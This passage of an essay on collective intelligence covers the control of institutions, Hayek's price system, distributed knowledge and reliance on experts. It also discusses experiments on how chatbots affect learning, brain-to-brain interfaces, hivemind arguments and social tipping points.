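The institutions that control collectives are collectives themselves. Parliament controlled the East India Company, but then someone had to control Parliament. If every controller needs another above it, the chain either never ends or ends with one that nobody controls. Richerson and Boyd argue that large societies need police and that other institutions must "police the police", which they never do perfectly. They add that elites always end up with more than their share. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* notes that social systems become more vulnerable to capture by elites as they grow.

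A defender of institutions can reply that control may run in a circle, so no group has to be at the top. Voters can remove legislators, who make the laws that judges apply, and judges can protect the right to vote. This arrangement also helps meet Ashby's requirement of variety, because it divides the work of control among thousands of people.

This removes the logical problem but leaves a practical one. A circle of controllers works only if its members are independent enough to oppose one another. If one party fills the courts, counts the votes and owns the newspapers, there may seem to be many controllers when there is only one. The circle also depends on people to do the work in each institution, and automation may change that.

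The short essay *The other superintelligence* raises a different objection, that countries are already more intelligent than any of their citizens and no individual can stop one. Even a charismatic leader needs followers, so they hold power together. This is largely right about individual control, but joint control doesn't require individual control, just as movers can together lift a piano that none of them could lift alone. The essay's own argument supports this. If Hitler needed followers, enough of them acting together could have stopped him, although each would have taken a terrible risk by moving first.

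List and Pettit's theorem is a more serious problem for joint control, because it makes it harder to say what people jointly want. The company buys the safety device that all its employees oppose because it follows their votes on the danger, the device and the cost. If they had voted on the purchase itself, the company would not have bought it. Their votes control the outcome under both procedures, even though the results are opposite. The employees can at least choose the procedure together, and change it if they dislike the results. In a country of many millions, the people who draft the question, set the order of votes or decide which court hears a case make part of that choice for everyone else.

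## Whether one person can know what a network of people knows

To steer a collective well, voters, judges and directors need to know something about what it is doing. Sharing other people's experience would probably require direct links between brains. But people already retrieve what others know, and sometimes come to understand it, by trading, talking and reading.

### What a buyer learns from a price

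The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that most of what a society knows could never reach a single mind. He wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) when economists disagreed about whether a central authority could plan an economy. In it, he grants that a planner who had all the facts about resources and preferences could work out by logic how best to use the resources. But the facts exist only in scattered and often contradictory pieces, held by different people.

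Hayek mainly means knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. He says a group of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, although someone would have to choose the experts. Local knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics lose it because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. A ministry might know that the country's ships have 10,000 tonnes of spare space this week without knowing that 40 tonnes of it will leave Hull tonight.

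Hayek's answer is the price system, which he illustrates with tin. Suppose a flood closes a large mine, and the price of tin rises from $30 to $36 a kilogram. A company that makes food cans uses a thinner coating of tin and moves some products to glass jars. Glassmakers get more orders and buy more sand and fuel. A solder manufacturer tries an alloy with less tin. Only a few people need to know about the flood. The companies would have done the same things if the price had risen as much because someone had found a profitable new use for tin. Hayek thinks it very significant that the cause makes no difference to them. He compares producers to an engineer watching a few dials.

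Distant events can change a price, but nobody can tell from the price alone which events changed it, because many different causes can produce the same price. This benefits most buyers, since they have less to learn.

The cause of a price change does matter for some decisions. If the can company is thinking of building a glass factory, it needs to know how long tin will stay expensive. A flooded mine may reopen within months, but a new use for tin could last for decades. People can usually find the cause of a single price change by reading the trade press or paying an analyst. But no one can find the cause of every price change, which is all Hayek's argument requires.

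Hayek's claim that local knowledge cannot reach a central authority is less true now than when he made it. Companies track ships, lorries and stock as they move, and their databases hold much of what only the person on the spot used to know. But a manager who owns such a database does not know everything in it, and still looks at a few summary figures. Hayek anticipated this, arguing that even a single mind with all the data for a small economy would not work through every connection each time something changed. It would have to give each resource a number that summed up its importance, much as a price does.

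### Information that no member carries

In the tin market, the miners know about the flood, but biologists have also described populations that depend on information no member has. In *Distributed Adaptations*, Lamm and Kolodny (2022) imagine frogs that live in dry country and have to find seasonal ponds. No frog remembers where the ponds are or could learn it from another frog. Each one moves towards the sound of several others croaking, which usually leads to water because frogs gather where they can live. The information is in the frogs' positions. Lamm and Kolodny call this a distributed adaptation, meaning the population is adapted to its environment although no individual carries the adaptation.

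In *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations*, Lamm, Finkel and Kolodny (2023) look for such adaptations in humans. They require that the information comes from collective behaviour over time, that no one person could pass all of it to another, and that its distribution among people helps explain why it is useful. Ordinary division of labour is only a weak case, because a potter can teach an apprentice everything a potter needs to know.

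Their most detailed example comes from Aboriginal hunter-gatherers in Australia. On rare occasions, some groups had to travel far beyond their usual range to reach water in a drought, fetch flint from a quarry, visit related groups or make a pilgrimage. They kept the geography they needed in songs, body paintings and drawn signs, which placed paths, streams and water holes within stories about the forces that shaped the world. In some cases, particular people took on part of this knowledge as they came of age. This knowledge fitted together with what neighbouring groups along the route knew about their own lands.

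A traveller could therefore retrieve a route in stages without anyone knowing the whole network. Retrieval depended on good relations with the people who knew the next stage, and Lamm and colleagues suggest this may have given groups a reason to keep the peace. Retrieval didn't require much understanding, since someone could follow a song to a water hole without knowing how earlier generations had found it.

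Knowledge stored this way can disappear if too few people remain. In a simple model by Lamm and Kolodny, the information exists only if at least a certain number of members behave in a certain way. If that number is 400 in a population of 1,000, the population can recover from a disaster that halves it to 500. If a second disaster leaves 250, the information is lost, members have on average fewer than one surviving offspring each, and the population dies out. Specialisation may carry a similar risk. In a model by Carmel and colleagues, it increases how much a population knows but can make the population less able to survive a sharp fall in numbers.

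People can lower *A* by storing information outside themselves. A road, a well or a book remains useful even after everyone who made it has died. But written records are a poor substitute for some skills. Lamm and colleagues point out that experts often cannot explain how they do what they do, and may have forgotten the steps they took to learn it. Learning some skills may also require many teachers, because no single person provides enough examples or can teach both beginners and advanced students.

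Lamm and colleagues assume that human groups use this kind of knowledge, and they focus on what would follow if so. The assumption is reasonable, but in their human examples the limit on what one person knows is often social. One person with enough time and permission might have learned all the songs along a route, so the lack of anyone who knew them all may reflect how these societies divided responsibility more than the limits of human memory. The frogs are a stricter case because the information changes whenever they move, although an outside observer could still record it, as with Krause's fish.

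### Relying on experts

Hayek set aside the problem of choosing experts, which the philosopher John Hardwig thinks affects nearly everything an educated person believes. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) considers a layperson who believes something because an expert has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient may believe that her irregular heartbeat is harmless because her cardiologist says so. She has not done the tests, does not know how to do them, could not judge the results, and may not understand why they matter. She can ask other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good, but then she is relying on those doctors.

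Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a patient's own diagnosis, for example, would be worse than a cardiologist's. He allows exceptions when the patient has grounds to think that an expert is lying, has a personal interest in the answer or is protecting a colleague. When the best experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend judgement or, if that is impossible, admit that the choice has no rational basis.

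Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team and its colleagues spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment, and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then analysed the data, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Even without the other four groups, the total is about 160 person-years, so no physicist could have done the work alone in one lifetime. Many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

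Hardwig offers two ways to describe what a team of physicists knows about the result of its experiment, and leaves the choice to the reader. Perhaps each physicist knows the result second-hand, without having all the evidence and possibly without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the team knows it, and a member can rightly say "we know" but not "I know". Under either description, no one understands the whole experiment. If the first is right, a person who retrieves a conclusion from a trustworthy source can know it, but if the second is right, that person has retrieved something only the group knows.

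Hardwig also claims that the layperson has no evidence for what the expert says, only evidence that the expert is competent. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this claim but agrees that experts depend on each other. Almassi seems right. Someone who doesn't know how a barometer works can still treat its reading as evidence about the weather if they have reason to think it reliable, and an expert's word can be evidence in the same way. This makes it easier for a person to know what a collective knows.

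Trusting an expert does not help a person understand what the expert knows. Hardwig imagines learning from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without knowing what either term means. A person in this position could repeat the sentence and would be right to trust it, but they could not say what follows from it or recognise a new finding that counted against it.

### Results that everyone has forgotten

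The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that a scientific community can know something that none of its members knows. According to Pharr's *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* gives the conditions for such knowledge: the claim must be true and accessible to the relevant members, and the community must produce statements, have ways of making them more likely to be true, and use them in further research or in action.

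Bird imagines two scientists. Dr Q. makes a discovery but dies without telling anyone, so the community never knows it. Dr N. publishes hers in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets it. Bird says the community still knows what Dr N. found, because any scientist could look it up.

Jennifer Lackey objects to this in *Socially extended knowledge*. As Povich reports her argument, a group can act only through its members, and knowing something should make it reasonable to act on it. If nobody remembers Dr N.'s result, and the community approves a drug whose safety happens to depend on it, the decision is right only by luck. Lackey concludes that the community is in a position to know the result but does not know it. She also supposes that most scientists come to believe the opposite, teach it and approve drugs based on it. It would then be odd to say that the community knows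 a result it denies.

Povich replies that the community in the drug example isn't acting on Dr N.'s result. It would be acting on the result if the journal article played a part in the decision, and he describes how this could happen without anyone being aware of the result. One automated system scans old papers for sound findings and passes Dr N.'s to a second system, which recommends a drug. An official then clicks a button to approve it. He answers the second objection by saying that scientists could have consulted their own archive, which is a reliable method, so the widespread false belief may be the one that lacks justification.

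The automated example shows how a community could act on a result that nobody remembers. But the official has hardly any access to that result, because the machine retrieves it and the official sees a recommendation, much as the can company saw a price. The community could come to know more in Bird's sense while each of its members knew no more than before. This matters more if Bird is also right that the aim of science is knowledge rather than, for example, understanding, a view described in Jhun's (2025) review of his 2022 book, *Knowing Science*. Science could then achieve its aim without anyone understanding what it had found.

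The dispute between Bird and Lackey matters less than it seems to for someone who wants to learn what the community knows. Bird requires that a scientist could retrieve the result, even if no one ever does, whereas Lackey doesn't count it as knowledge until someone has. On either account, the same results are available, and the reader still has to think to look for them.

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found two sets of medical papers that together suggested a treatment nobody seemed to have noticed. One set reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tended to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. A small trial published in 1989 found that it did help patients who had the syndrome without another underlying disease. Before 1986,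 any doctor could have looked up either finding. The conclusion was harder to find because no paper stated it, and a doctor would have had to suspect the connection to know what to search for.

### How long it would take to read Wikipedia

Even when everything is written down in one place, a person has limited time to read it. The English Wikipedia contains about five billion words. An adult reading 250 words a minute would need

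5,000,000,000 ÷ 250 = 20,000,000 minutes,

or about 333,000 hours. That is 38 years without sleeping or eating. At eight hours a day, it is 114 years.

The reader would probably never catch up. In eight hours, the reader can read 120,000 words, and the site gains roughly 500 new articles a day. If the new articles average more than 240 words, the reader falls further behind every day, even without counting additions to old articles.

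Summaries would shorten the reading but omit most of the detail. If someone reduced each of the seven million articles to a ten-word sentence, the resulting 70 million words would take about 19 months to read at eight hours a day. By the end, the reader would have seen one fact about each subject and forgotten most of them.

These estimates make the task look easier than it is. A speed of 250 words a minute is reasonable for ordinary prose but too fast for an article on algebraic topology. Wikipedia is also a small part of what people have written, and it leaves out most of the local and temporary knowledge that concerned Hayek.

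### What search engines and language models change

People usually want the answer to a single question, and hardly anyone wants to read all of Wikipedia. A search engine can find the right page in under a second, so retrieval is barely a limit when someone has written the answer down. A person still can't know everything at once, because they can take in answers only as fast as they can read.

Language models remove some further obstacles. A search engine works best for people who already know the right words, but someone who has never heard of Raynaud's syndrome can ask a chatbot why their fingers go white in the cold, in almost any major language, and get an explanation drawn from many documents. A model may also suggest a connection that no single document states, as Swanson did, although someone would still have to test it.

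Neither tool can retrieve knowledge that nobody has recorded. Users also face Hardwig's problem in a new form. They can often judge a human expert by training, reputation and motives, but these are less informative about a chatbot, which may answer one question correctly and the next incorrectly in the same confident tone. Users can check the sources it cites, but they then have to read those sources, which may include papers they cannot assess.

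A person can get an answer from a language model without understanding it, and the same would be true of the closer interfaces that Heylighen expects. Several recent experiments have tested whether getting answers from a language model increases or reduces people's understanding.

*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In one, participants used either a chatbot or web search to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Chatbot users wrote shorter and less original advice. People tended to learn less deeply from a model's summary even when it contained the same basic facts as the web pages. Melumad and Yun think this is because searchers have to find and combine the information themselves. But advice is an indirect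 measure of understanding, and some participants may have written less simply because they had put less effort into the search.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with practice problems in mathematics. Students with a standard chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than those with only their books and notes. When they later took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A second version of the chatbot gave hints instead of answers. Its users did even better in practice, and on the exam they did about as well as the students who had worked without AI.

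Adults learning a skill for work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored much better than those who mostly had it write the code. This second comparison is less reliable because people chose how to use the assistant, and the keener learners may have asked more questions.

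AI can also improve understanding. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had written the tutor's instructions carefully, given it correct solutions and made it guide students one step at a time. The study covered only two lessons and tested students soon afterwards, so it does not show how much they would remember a year later.

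The results are compatible because the tools that helped people learn made them do some of the thinking, while the ones that harmed learning let them skip it. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes. That should improve the information people can retrieve, but it would not by itself improve their understanding, because a student can copy a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

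For many purposes, a person who always has the tool doesn't need to pass a test without it, but they do need to know when to doubt its answers. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had people solve 20 logic problems with a chatbot's help. The participants did better than people normally do without help, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Someone who makes this mistake about a collective's knowledge will think they understand information they have only retrieved.

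Even with an excellent tutor, each person would have to choose what to understand. At one hour per article, learning all of the English Wikipedia would take about 2,400 years of eight-hour days.

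## Whether linking brains directly would give access to a shared mind

Reading and talking don't let people have each other's experiences, but Turchin expected direct links between their nervous systems to merge them into a single being. Simple direct links have existed since 2013, when researchers at the University of Washington detected one person's intention to move and used a magnetic pulse to make another person's hand move. The sender briefly controlled the other person's hand but learned nothing about that person's thoughts.

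### Three people and a falling block

Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, describe what they believe was the first link between more than two human brains that needed no surgery. Three people in separate rooms played a simple game like Tetris. A block was about to fall towards a line with gaps in it, and they had to decide whether to turn it round so that it would fit. Two of them, the Senders, could see the block and the line. The third, the Receiver, made the decision but could see only the block. Each round had four steps:

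1. Each Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to answer "yes, turn it", or at one flashing 15 times a second to answer "no".
2. Electrodes on the Sender's scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called EEG. Over ten seconds, a computer checked which of the two rhythms was stronger.
3. The computer passed the answers to a magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head. For "yes", the coil gave a pulse strong enough to make the Receiver see a flash of light. For "no", it gave a weaker pulse and the Receiver saw nothing. The two Senders' answers arrived eight seconds apart.
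4. The Receiver made a decision and communicated it by looking at one of two flashing lights, as the Senders had.

The block then fell halfway, the Senders saw what the Receiver had done, and everyone played another round in which they could correct a mistake.

Five groups played 16 games each and got an average of 13 right, or 81 percent, where guessing would have given 8. The software also made one Sender in each group unreliable by sending the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 games. Over the session, the Receivers came to follow the reliable Sender more closely.

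The Receivers learned "yes" or "no", but they did not see the line or share a Sender's thoughts. A flash meant "turn it" only because everyone had agreed on a code, and a prompt on the screen showed whose answer was arriving. A lamp in the Receiver's room could have carried the same message. BrainNet gave the Receivers a new way to retrieve information but no access to the Senders' experience.

### Linked animals

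Researchers can use implants in animals that they would not put into healthy people. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) placed electrodes in the part of rats' brains that handles touch. In a memory test, they stimulated one rat's brain with one of two patterns. A computer used the activity of the rat's neurons to identify the pattern, then delivered it to a second rat, then a third, then back to the first. The computer identified the pattern correctly at all four steps in 35 percent of attempts, compared with about 6 percent by chance and 16 percent when a single rat did all four steps. The 35 percent rate works out to roughly 77 percent accuracy per step.

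Researchers also used a network of three rats to forecast rain. One rat received a stimulation pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received patterns for air pressure. The computer decoded their responses, applied a rule that rain is more likely when temperature rises and pressure falls, and sent the result to all three rats as another pattern. The network was right 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without stimulation. But the rule was in the software, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the rats did not know what problem they were solving or that they were working together, so they had no access to any information about the weather that the network held.

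*Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which monkeys jointly controlled a virtual arm. In one version, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal position and another its vertical position. A computer combined signals from their brains but did not send signals from one brain into the other, so the monkeys could act jointly without sharing each other's thoughts.

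### Implants in people

The most impressive recent results come from implants that connect one person to a computer. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease, who could no longer speak clearly, talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and the computer got about 97 percent of the words right. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy. They also tested a safeguard in which the system starts decoding only after the user thinks of a password.

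These devices read from the brain, but a brain-to-brain link must also write to another brain, which is harder to do in detail. Discover Magazine quotes two neuroscientists who point out that after decades of work, everyone with an artificial retina was still legally blind. A trial published in 2025 has since let some people with damaged retinas read letters again, but restoring that ability is far from transmitting a thought.

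The 2026 survey *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* still uses the BrainNet design to illustrate how several brains could work together. It predicts that faster wireless networks will help make an "Internet of Brains" possible in practice. A faster network would have made little difference to BrainNet, because the system spent nearly all its time reading signals from the scalp and waiting until it was safe to deliver the next pulse.

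### Bits per second

BrainNet's speed is easy to estimate. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the Receiver's decision revealed about each Sender's. A perfect match would have scored 1 bit per round and no relationship would have scored 0. The reliable Senders scored 0.336 and the unreliable ones 0.051, although the small number of games may have inflated both figures by about 0.045. A round took at least 28 seconds: ten to read the Senders, eight between pulses and ten to read the Receiver. The rate for a reliable Sender was therefore at most about

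0.336 ÷ 28 = 0.012 bits per second.

By one estimate, speech is thousands of times faster than existing brain-to-brain links. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and found that all of them convey about 39 bits per second. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from the French research agency CNRS, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language, and people speak faster when each syllable carries less. A speaker needs about 8 syllables a second to reach 39 bits at 5 bits a syllable, but only about 5 at 8 bits a syllable.

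*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour in general runs at only about 10 bits a second. Its estimate for English speech is 13, based on 160 words a minute, five letters a word and about 1 bit a letter.

The two figures for speech differ mainly because they are based on different amounts of context. Coupé and colleagues estimate how predictable a syllable is from the one before it. The figure of 1 bit a letter comes from experiments by Claude Shannon, in which people guessed the next letter from a long stretch of text. Many syllables can follow "ry", but someone who has heard "thank you very" can guess "much" almost every time, and so learns very little from hearing it. Zheng and Meister also assume a fairly slow speaker. Both figures can be right, but the lower one is closer to how much a listener learns.

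| Channel | Bits per second | How the figure was reached |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, reliable Sender to Receiver | About 0.01 | Calculated above |
| Speech through the 2024 implant | About 3 | 32 words a minute, at 1 bit a letter |
| Typing in English | 10 | 120 words a minute, at 1 bit a letter |
| Speech in English | 13 | 160 words a minute, at 1 bit a letter |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables a second, times bits a syllable |
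| Optic nerve | Up to 100 million | Estimated capacity of its million fibres |

### What a limit inside the brain would mean

Zheng and Meister think the brain, rather than the mouth or fingers, limits how fast people communicate. If so, a link that bypassed the mouth and fingers might not make communication much faster. Their evidence includes people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A world-record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second, while hardly moving. Competitors who memorise packs of cards or strings of digits reach similar rates.

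The limit is approximate. Values in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to 30–50 for recognising objects in half a second. Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the eyes take in. If Zheng and Meister are right, a person with a perfect link to someone else's brain could use only a few dozen bits per second of what came through it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) repeats their half-joking prediction that typing through an extremely advanced implant may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

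This is a strong argument against expecting brain links to let people exchange facts or instructions much faster than they do now, but a weaker one against expecting them to let people share experience. Zheng and Meister count only information that affects what a person does in a task. If someone only has to say whether the sun has set, they would ignore how the red of the sunset looks to that person. They reply that people greatly overestimate how much detail they see, which is true at the edges of vision. But even a slow link might be valuable. A friend needs only one bit to tell you whether they are tasting coffee or tea, but a text message of any length wouldn't let you taste it yourself.

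### How two minds might become one

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider a much stronger link, in which two brains are connected as closely as the two halves of one brain and each person can consciously recall anything the other can. If an economist and a physicist merged in this way, they might notice a connection between their fields that neither could see alone, because neither would have known what to ask the other. Swanson found such a connection by reading two sets of medical papers, but the merged pair would not have to search.

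The corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, joins the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging two minds would take at least millions of connections. Neuralink's first human implants had 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 fibres in the corpus callosum.

Sotala and Valpola predict that connecting two brains would produce one mind with one stream of conscious thought. They reason from the reverse case, patients whose corpus callosum surgeons have cut to treat epilepsy. In some experiments, each half of these patients' brains seems to have its own knowledge and attention, as if it were a separate mind. The prediction is less certain than they suggest. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two such patients could not compare pictures shown to different halves of the brain, but could say whether something had appeared anywhere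 in view and where. The researchers took this as evidence of a single consciousness with divided perception. If they are right, cutting the connection does not clearly create a second mind, so connecting two people's brains might not merge their minds.

Sotala and Valpola also describe how merging might work. At any moment, different parts of the brain represent competing interpretations of what is going on. Each part gets support from the others, and the interpretation with the most support becomes conscious. A newly connected brain could join this competition, but each brain would first have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least days, and more likely months or years.

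Sotala and Valpola prefer to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that each person would first learn to use as part of their own. Linked exocortices could store shared memories, so each person could remember what the others had learned while still thinking their own thoughts. Sotala and Valpola say they leave out most of the engineering, and nobody has built anything like it. They also don't know whether people could share memories without sharing preferences.

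### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that merging could be desirable. They distinguish two kinds of unity between people. People have rational unity when they share beliefs, goals and plans, as the members of a well-run company might. They have phenomenological unity when they in some sense see, hear or feel the same thing. Both come in degrees, and Danaher and Petersen think people already increase both when they coordinate by text message or share videos of what they have seen. They imagine a grandmother watching through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps.

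They give four reasons to go further. People value intimacy, which separate minds limit. Large problems increasingly need more coordination than individuals can manage. People who did not see themselves as separate might be less selfish. A person who became part of something larger and longer-lived might find more meaning in life.

These reasons depend on how far the merging goes. Danaher and Petersen also defend the extreme case, in which the members have dissolved into the collective and nobody could recover them as separate people. They compare joining it to euthanasia, since the self would end, and argue that a person could rationally agree to this for the sake of something better. They sensibly suggest that people try moderate versions before doing anything irreversible.

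Merging minds might be good in some sense without giving an individual access to the merged mind. A person who wants to be closer to their spouse would not get what they wanted if neither of them still existed afterwards. Danaher and Petersen reply that separateness may not be essential to intimacy, and that a merged mind could be an individual in its own right, with the values people now attach to individuals. But the new individual would then have the access, and whether the original people survive in it depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On some theories, a merged mind that remembers being two people is both of them. On others, it is a new person and the original two no longer exist.

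### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 joined at the head, are the closest thing to a natural experiment. Scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami. The thalamus passes most signals from the senses to the cortex, so a signal from one girl's eyes or tongue might reach the other girl's brain.

The family of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined, say that the girls share sensations. Susan Dominus wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Their family and doctors also believed that each could see some of what the other saw. When a doctor covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light into her sister's, electrodes on the first girl's scalp picked up a response.

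If these reports are accurate, two people can share some sensations and still be two people. The ketchup story is good evidence of this, since the girls seem to have experienced the same taste but disagreed about it. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, they had some phenomenological unity without complete rational unity.

However, the evidence is thin. The doctor did not publish the test with the light, and electrodes on one twin's scalp might pick up activity from the other's brain because the two brains are so close. Most of what is known comes from the family, journalists and documentaries, and there seem to be no published, detailed controlled experiments on what each twin experiences. Even good experiments might not show whether the twins share one experience or have two separate but similar ones. The twins' brains have been connected since before birth, so adults who linked their brains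 might never learn to share sensations in the same way.

### A conscious group whose members don't notice

People might be part of a shared mind without any special link between their brains. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that a country may already have experiences of its own. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. If it is true, people are conscious because of how their matter is organised and what it does.

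Schwitzgebel asks materialists to imagine aliens that look like woolly mammoths. They talk and make plans, but have millions of insects in their heads in place of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system. It would seem prejudiced to deny that the aliens were conscious just because of what their brains were made of. If they are conscious, then a conscious being can have parts that are separate animals. The United States also has parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it responds to threats, pursues goals and keeps track of its own condition. Schwitzgebel concludes that materialists who accept that the aliens are conscious have no good reason to rule out that a country is too.

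One objection to the idea that a country could be conscious is that a conscious whole can never have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel finds this rule arbitrary because it implies that you would stop being conscious if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even if you behaved exactly as before. A better objection may be that a country isn't organised in the right way, since it does many things a mind does but much less quickly and coherently. Nobody knows exactly which kind of organisation consciousness requires, so neither side can settle the matter. Schwitzgebel allows that some readers may prefer to doubt materialism.

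Even if he is right, citizens would have no access to the country's experiences. An insect in the alien's head doesn't know what the alien is thinking, and Americans are not aware of a national mind. Danaher and Petersen say that if his argument works, nearly everyone already belongs to a phenomenologically unified hivemind. This does not follow, because their definition requires the members to share an experience, and a country could feel something that none of its people feel.

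### Between exchanging messages and merging completely

These cases suggest a dilemma for anyone who hopes to access a shared mind through a brain link. A weak link, like BrainNet's, lets separate people send each other messages, which they can already do by talking. But a link strong enough to merge them may leave no separate person to access the shared mind.

The dilemma is not conclusive, because brains can be linked to different degrees. If the reports are right, the Hogan twins share more than messages but have not merged. Linked exocortices would be another intermediate case, with shared memories but separate streams of thought. People might also merge for an hour and then separate. Sotala and Valpola doubt that this would help much, because afterward neither person could consult the other's knowledge, and each would keep only what their own brain had stored while they were merged.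 Sotala and Valpola also don't know whether long-merged minds could separate safely.

A person could probably gain access to some of another person's experience without ceasing to exist, if engineers could build the link. It is much harder to see how this would work for a collective of millions. If a million people each produced 10 bits per second of the kind Zheng and Meister measure, a member who could take in 10 bits per second could follow only one millionth of the total. The network would have to pass on only some people's experience or summarise everyone's, and a summary would be a message, much like a price, rather than direct access to that experience.

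Sharing a neighbour's experience is also different from sharing the collective's. In Krause's shoal of fish that prefer the dark, a fish that felt everything its neighbour felt would know how bright the water was in two places, but not which direction led to darker water.

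## How far one person or a small group can steer a collective

People can change what a collective does without knowing everything it knows. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a few people can change. The 194 participants, recruited online, were split into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both people typed a name for a face on the screen. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name, although nobody knew how big the group was and their only incentive was to match their next partner.

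The researchers then added confederates to each group, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members, only 6 percent of the other members, on average, were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the others adopted the new name. One of the successful minorities had only one more person than a minority that failed.

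### Why a group tips

Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a model in which people remember what their recent partners did and choose the name most likely to match their next partner's. Suppose everyone remembers 12 partners and uses the name most of them used, choosing at random if the two names are tied. If 20 percent of the group is committed to the new name, an ordinary member will at first use it only about 1.2 percent of the time. This makes the new name slightly more common, so a few more ordinary members use it, but their use levels off at about 1.6 percent.

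If 25 percent of the group are committed to a new name, 3.4 percent of ordinary members use it at first. People therefore meet it in 27.6 percent of their encounters, which raises the share of ordinary members using it to 5.4 percent. They then meet it in 29 percent of encounters, and the share rises to about 7 percent. Each increase causes another until nearly everyone has switched. In the researchers' own simulations of large populations, the tipping point is 24.3 percent. It is higher if people have longer memories, but stays well below 50 percent even if they remember more than 100 encounters.

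The extra person made the difference only because several others were already committed. A lone dissenter in a group of 24, about 4 percent of it, would have had almost no effect, as Haff's rule of impotence predicts. The minority as a whole came much closer to control, since it achieved its goal in all five groups where it was large enough. But the researchers had chosen its goal and recruited its members. Someone who can pay or persuade a quarter of a group may be able to steer it, and online, one person might manage it by running many accounts. Centola and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the Chinese government rewards people for posting anonymously on social media to shift the conversation towards national pride and away from grievances.

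Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, whereas people often have strong feelings about real customs. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory test in which participants gradually came to prefer a different norm from the existing one. Each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the existing norm against the disadvantage of differing from others. Many groups kept the norm even after it had come to harm them.

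### Influencing a result without choosing it

In most collectives, people make small contributions without planning to act together. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment on a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people chose without knowing what anyone else had done. The experiment split the others among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same 48 songs and no downloads, so the researchers could compare eight outcomes from the same starting point.

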